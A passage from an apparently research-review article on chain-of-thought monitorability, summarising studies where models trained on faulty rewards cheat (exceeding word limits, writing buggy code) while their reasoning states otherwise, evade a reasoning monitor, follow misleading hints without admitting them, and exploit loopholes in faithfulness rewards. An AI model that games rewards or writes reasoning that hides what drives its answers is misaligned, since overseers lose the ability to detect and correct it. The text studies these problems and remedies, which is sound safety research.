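In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied training in which the reward itself is faulty. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that favoured something else. They used two GPT-OSS models and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and repeated each run three times. The last two columns are averages over the three models trained with the faulty reward.

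| Instructions | Faulty reward favours | Responses that cheat (%) | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100 | 0.21 |
| Score two responses that people rated equally | Preferring the one from Gemini to the one from Claude | 98 | 0.02 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 62 | 0.16 |

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, saw the instructions and reasoning but not the final output. Its score combines how often it detects cheating with how rarely it raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. It flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. In the first task, models planned to stay within the word limit but then wrote up to three times that many words. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

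Neither reward depended on the reasoning text, so the models had no direct incentive to hide anything. But once a model exceeds the limit regardless of what it planned, a sentence about respecting the limit doesn't affect the reward, so neither outcome training nor branch credit would remove that sentence.

The problem also occurs when the instructions and the reward don't openly conflict. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor's average score was 0.19, about the same as before. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover, which revealed that the answer would be long.

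Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy, called reward description training, which does not require knowing the fault in advance:

1. During an ordinary training run, the program regularly samples responses to 50 held-out questions and saves them with their rewards.
2. A language model reads responses to the five questions with the most varied rewards and writes eight guesses at what the reward favours.
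3. The program adds each guess to the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. A second training run starts from the untrained model. Half of the responses to each question come from prompts that include the guess, but the update trains the model to produce them without it.

The monitor then caught 85% of the cheating, and its average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The reasoning now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On the judging task, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward.

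A developer who discovers that the reward favours buggy programs would normally fix the reward, so the guess may be more valuable than the training that follows. It is also unclear how much the new statements influence the output. Yan and Hewitt had the untrained model write the output from the reasoning. In programming, it cheated 28 percentage points more often with the new reasoning than with the old. On the word-limit task, it cheated nearly the same amount with both.

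### Models that need less written reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the effects of reinforcement learning, pretraining, architecture, and training on text written by other models. It also tracks models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning text contains, both of which could make monitoring harder.

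Lower perplexity in pretraining, meaning better prediction of ordinary text, improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model that can hide its reasoning may still write it openly, so the study is better evidence that the risk is growing than that models are hiding their reasoning.

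draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. The post notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which could increase this ability further by allowing more computation before each token. It calls on all leading laboratories to publish how the two measures are related in their models.

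These results limit what experiments on small models can show. A model with a few billion parameters often has to write intermediate results to solve a hard problem, so rewarding it for relying on the text reinforces what it already needs to do, whereas a stronger model may have to learn to rely on text it doesn't need. Most of the remedies have been tried only on models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

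### Rewards for importance and sufficiency

Small models don't always need their reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this dependence by cutting the reasoning after each token and making the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability, after the first $k$ tokens, of the answer the model eventually gave, and $p_T$ the probability of the same answer after all $T$ tokens. The *causal importance* of the reasoning is

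$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero if they are equal and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ with natural logarithms. Suppose the probability of answering 2,500 for the sum of the odd numbers is 0.2 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 afterwards. The divergence is 0.28 in the first half and zero in the second, so the causal importance is 0.14.

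A second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether the reasoning determines the answer without the question. The program deletes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model twice, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Unlike the rewards from listener models, this score doesn't require the second model to agree with the model that wrote the reasoning.

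A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks using only outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17, so training had no consistent effect on either score. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

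The paper tests two remedies. For eight tasks where both scores were near zero, the model first learned to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After training on 64 explanations and further reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved, which suggests that the original model had seldom produced useful reasoning that training could reinforce.

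The other remedy adds one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Rewarding either score generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Both rewards have loopholes. For example, a model can raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring.

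A less obvious loophole is that a model can raise causal importance by delaying useful information. In the example, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.25 when the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 comes 90% of the way through the text instead of halfway, even if the argument is no better. The model could delay the jump by padding the beginning or saying nothing useful until the end.

### Side effects of deleting steps and inserting mistakes

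*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards with two others. *Early answering* also cuts the reasoning short, but rewards the model for each cut that changes the answer. *Adding mistakes* inserts an error into a step, has the model continue, and rewards it if the final answer changes.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles about family and work relationships and on number grids with missing entries. They then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle, chosen because reasoning helps with them. In a separate test, they added a hint that suggested a wrong answer. The table includes the results for CRoS, their own method.

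| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) | Admits using the hint (%) | Gives in to hints (%) | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 | 1,331 |
| None | 41.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 1,890 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 350 |
| Causal importance | 34.2 | 10.7 | 19.1 | 316 |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 754 |
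| Sufficiency | 43.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 | – |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 | 1,762 |

The two rewards based on cutting the text made the reasoning short and vague. A language model rated 41% of steps as informative after training with early answering and 31% after training with causal importance, compared with 52% for outcome rewards alone. Fewer than a third of the responses explicitly derived their answer. Yu and colleagues explain that a model with uninformative reasoning has to guess, so a cut is more likely to change its answer and earn a reward.

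Adding mistakes had a different side effect, which was to discourage correction. If a model notices an inserted error and corrects it, the answer stays the same and the model gets no reward. The share of responses with phrases such as "wait" or "actually" fell to 12%, compared with 18% for outcome rewards alone. On a number puzzle, the model tried out a calculation in 31% of steps instead of 80%.

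The harm from rewarding causal importance depends on the training data, and a model does not always learn to use the loophole. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the number grids alone, it reached 43.4% on the new puzzles with this reward and 39.2% with outcome rewards. This result fits better with the earlier finding that the reward leaves accuracy intact.

### Scrambling the steps

CRoS keeps every step and changes only the order. The program splits a response into a chain of thought $s$ and an answer $a$, treating each line of $s$ as a step. It makes $M$ scrambled versions $\tilde s^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde s^{(M)}$, two by default, and rejects any that stay too close to the original order. It then computes

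$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\tilde s^{(j)}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the tokens of the answer. This copy sees the question and one version of the reasoning. If $\ell$ is −0.1 with the original order and −0.7 and −0.9 with the two scrambled ones, $F$ is 0.7.

The program ranks the correct responses to each problem by $F$, rather than using $F$ directly as a reward, and adds a bonus that rises in equal steps from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest. With four correct responses, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Wrong responses get no bonus, so the model gains nothing by making a wrong answer depend on the order of its steps.

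Sensitivity to order can differ from reliance on the reasoning. In the sum of the odd numbers, scrambling could put the miscount last and make the frozen model answer 5,000. A solution without the miscount contains no competing total, so scrambling it might hardly change the answer. CRoS could therefore favour the solution with a corrected mistake over the one with no mistake. A solution that adds up several independent parts has the opposite problem, because the answer may depend on every line but not on their order.

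$F$ is also limited because it is measured on a frozen copy of the original model. During training, the policy may learn to find the answer without its reasoning, while the frozen copy still needs the text in the right order. $F$ would then be high even though the policy does not use its reasoning. In this respect, CRoS is closer to a measure of how informative the text is to a fixed model.

Yu and colleagues present evidence that CRoS depends less than other measures on where information appears. They inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in the reasoning. The early-answering score varied from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. But these scores have different scales, and in relative terms the CRoS score varied more than the adding-mistakes score, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5.

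The gain in accuracy is uncertain. On 500 problems, CRoS scored 46.8% and outcome training scored 43.8%, but the standard error of that difference is about three points if the two results are independent. With 2,500 problems, the scores were 44.9% and 43.6%. CRoS also led on average across difficulty levels, by 40.2% to 38.5%, and on a 12-billion-parameter model, by 53.6% to 50.6%. A small benefit is plausible, but the three-point lead on 500 problems probably overstates it.

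### What admitting a hint shows

The difference in hint acknowledgement is larger and harder to attribute to chance. Yu and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, added a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched to that answer. A language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The share of these cases with an acknowledgement was 20.2% in the untrained model and 34.0% after CRoS training. Under a stricter test that required the text to name the hint's source, the share was 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for outcome training.

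In one example, the task is to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. Metadata in the prompt suggests 0.24609375, but the right answer is 0.234375. The model trained by adding mistakes writes out the correct product and then states the suggested number as its result. The CRoS model calculates the right answer, writes that the metadata gives a different one, and still gives the metadata's number as its answer.

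The CRoS model was more open about the hints it followed, but it followed them 21.8% of the time, about twice as often as the model before training. If the rates of following and admitting hints can be combined, the CRoS model followed a hint without admitting it on roughly 14% of questions, compared with 11% after outcome training and 8% before training. It was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

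Yu and colleagues suggest that relying more on its reasoning makes a model more likely to carry a bad idea from that reasoning into its answer. Similarly, Basu and Chakraborty found that, among 11 models, those whose answers depended more on single steps gave in to users more often. The correlation was 0.53, which could be due to chance with so few models.

Hint tests also cover an easy form of unfaithfulness, because the cause is a sentence in the prompt that the model can name and a monitor can look for. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the model learned to cheat during training, and the prompts contained no sign of it. The model in the loan experiment also learned its nationality rule in training, although the nationality appeared in each application. A model that mentions a professor's suggestion may still say nothing about habits it learned in training. No one has tested whether CRoS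 helps with them.

### Resampling after an unsupported sentence

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes FaithRL, a method that combines step scores with a small tree of branches. The model answers a question from a source document, and a scoring model compares each sentence of the reasoning with the document. The program cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and samples a new ending from the text before that sentence. If the document supports every sentence, the program samples another complete response instead, which keeps the number of responses the same as in GRPO.

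Let $R$ be the reward of the original response and $R'$ the reward of the new one. Each can be written as the average of the two plus or minus half the difference:

$$R = \frac{R+R'}{2} - \frac{R'-R}{2}, \qquad R' = \frac{R+R'}{2} + \frac{R'-R}{2}$$

The shared prefix appears in both responses, so the half-differences in reward, $\pm(R'-R)/2$, cancel and its average reward is $(R+R')/2$. The endings' rewards differ by $R'-R$. If the original response fails and the new one succeeds, the prefix receives 0.5, while the contrast between the endings gives −0.5 to the old ending and +0.5 to the new one. These values equal the segment advantages in a tree with two leaves.

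The credit for each ending also includes the shared average of 0.5, unless GRPO subtracts a baseline of 0.5, which cancels it. If other responses to the problem do better, both endings get less credit, but their credits still differ by 1 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The resampled ending isn't always better. If the original response reaches the right answer despite an unsupported sentence and the new one fails, the comparison favours the original. FaithRL therefore also scores sentences directly. When the answer is right, each sentence in the reasoning gets +1 if the document supports it and −1 if it doesn't. When the answer is wrong, every token shares the reward for the answer.

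Nie and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses. Before further training, 67.4% of its answers to questions about news articles were supported by the article, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. The table shows averages over five question-answering benchmarks. FSPO is an earlier method that averages the sentence scores over a response.

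| Training | Overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Answers supported by the document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 66.2 |
| GRPO | 38.7 | 77.3 |
| FSPO | 54.2 | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8 |

These are large gains, but "faithful" here means that the source document supports a sentence, not that the sentence reflects what determined the model's answer. A model could copy accurate sentences from the document and choose its answer for another reason. A truthful remark such as "I am relying on the professor's note" might count as unsupported, because the document says nothing about the model's reasons. Training would then discourage the model from disclosing what influenced its answer, which is what tests of the other kind of faithfulness check.

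### Dropping a step, changing the question or asking a reviewer

Basu and Chakraborty propose contrastive step reinforcement (CoSR), which directly rewards steps that affect the answer. During training, the program removes a random step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. This discourages idle remarks, but it also discourages checking a result a second way, because a solution with a good check can still reach the same answer after losing a step.

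They tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.141 with CoSR and −0.343 with GRPO. They describe this reward as a measure of task performance, so it doesn't show whether the steps had more effect on the answers. A second version adds a limit meant to guarantee that they do. It tracks

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\|\,P_\theta(a \mid x, z_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

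where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $z$ is the full reasoning and $z_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$. Training must keep $V$ above −0.05. But the divergence can never be negative, so this limit has no effect. The measured value was also only 0.0000035, which means that removing a step hardly changed the distribution of answers. By the paper's own measure, the reasoning remained almost irrelevant.

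Like branch credit, these methods leave the prompt unchanged, so they can miss the influence of a hint. *Counterfactual simulation training*, developed by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, addresses this. As Basu and Chakraborty describe it, the method rewards reasoning that helps another model, the simulator, predict what the trained model would do with a changed input. If the trained model gave a textbook argument for B, the simulator would predict B even without the professor's note, but if it said it chose B because of the note, that would help the simulator predict that removing the note would change the answer.

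This method comes closer to measuring faithfulness than testing whether the answer depends on the text. But the program has to choose which changes to make, and Yan and Hewitt object that such methods assume developers already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The simulator also requires more compute, since the original work used one with 235 billion parameters.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is the average amount by which the text reduces uncertainty about that output. The reward needs neither labels nor a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on artificial documents, and monitorability improved in all three. On models without such damage,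 monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses.

However, text can predict the output without revealing its cause, as the textbook argument for B does. If a model exceeds a word limit every time, the outcome is already certain, so admitting it adds no mutual information. The method should therefore work best for behaviour that varies between responses.

An untested proposal, *deliberative credit assignment*, would have a reviewer model read each response and decide how to distribute the reward. The reviewer could give credit to an honest sentence about a hint even if the sentence had no effect on the answer, which branch credit cannot do. It could also withhold credit from a persuasive argument that the model did not use, if it could tell that the argument was unused. But the reviewer sees only the text, so the model could learn to earn credit by writing admissions and careful-looking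 checks that play no part in producing the answer.
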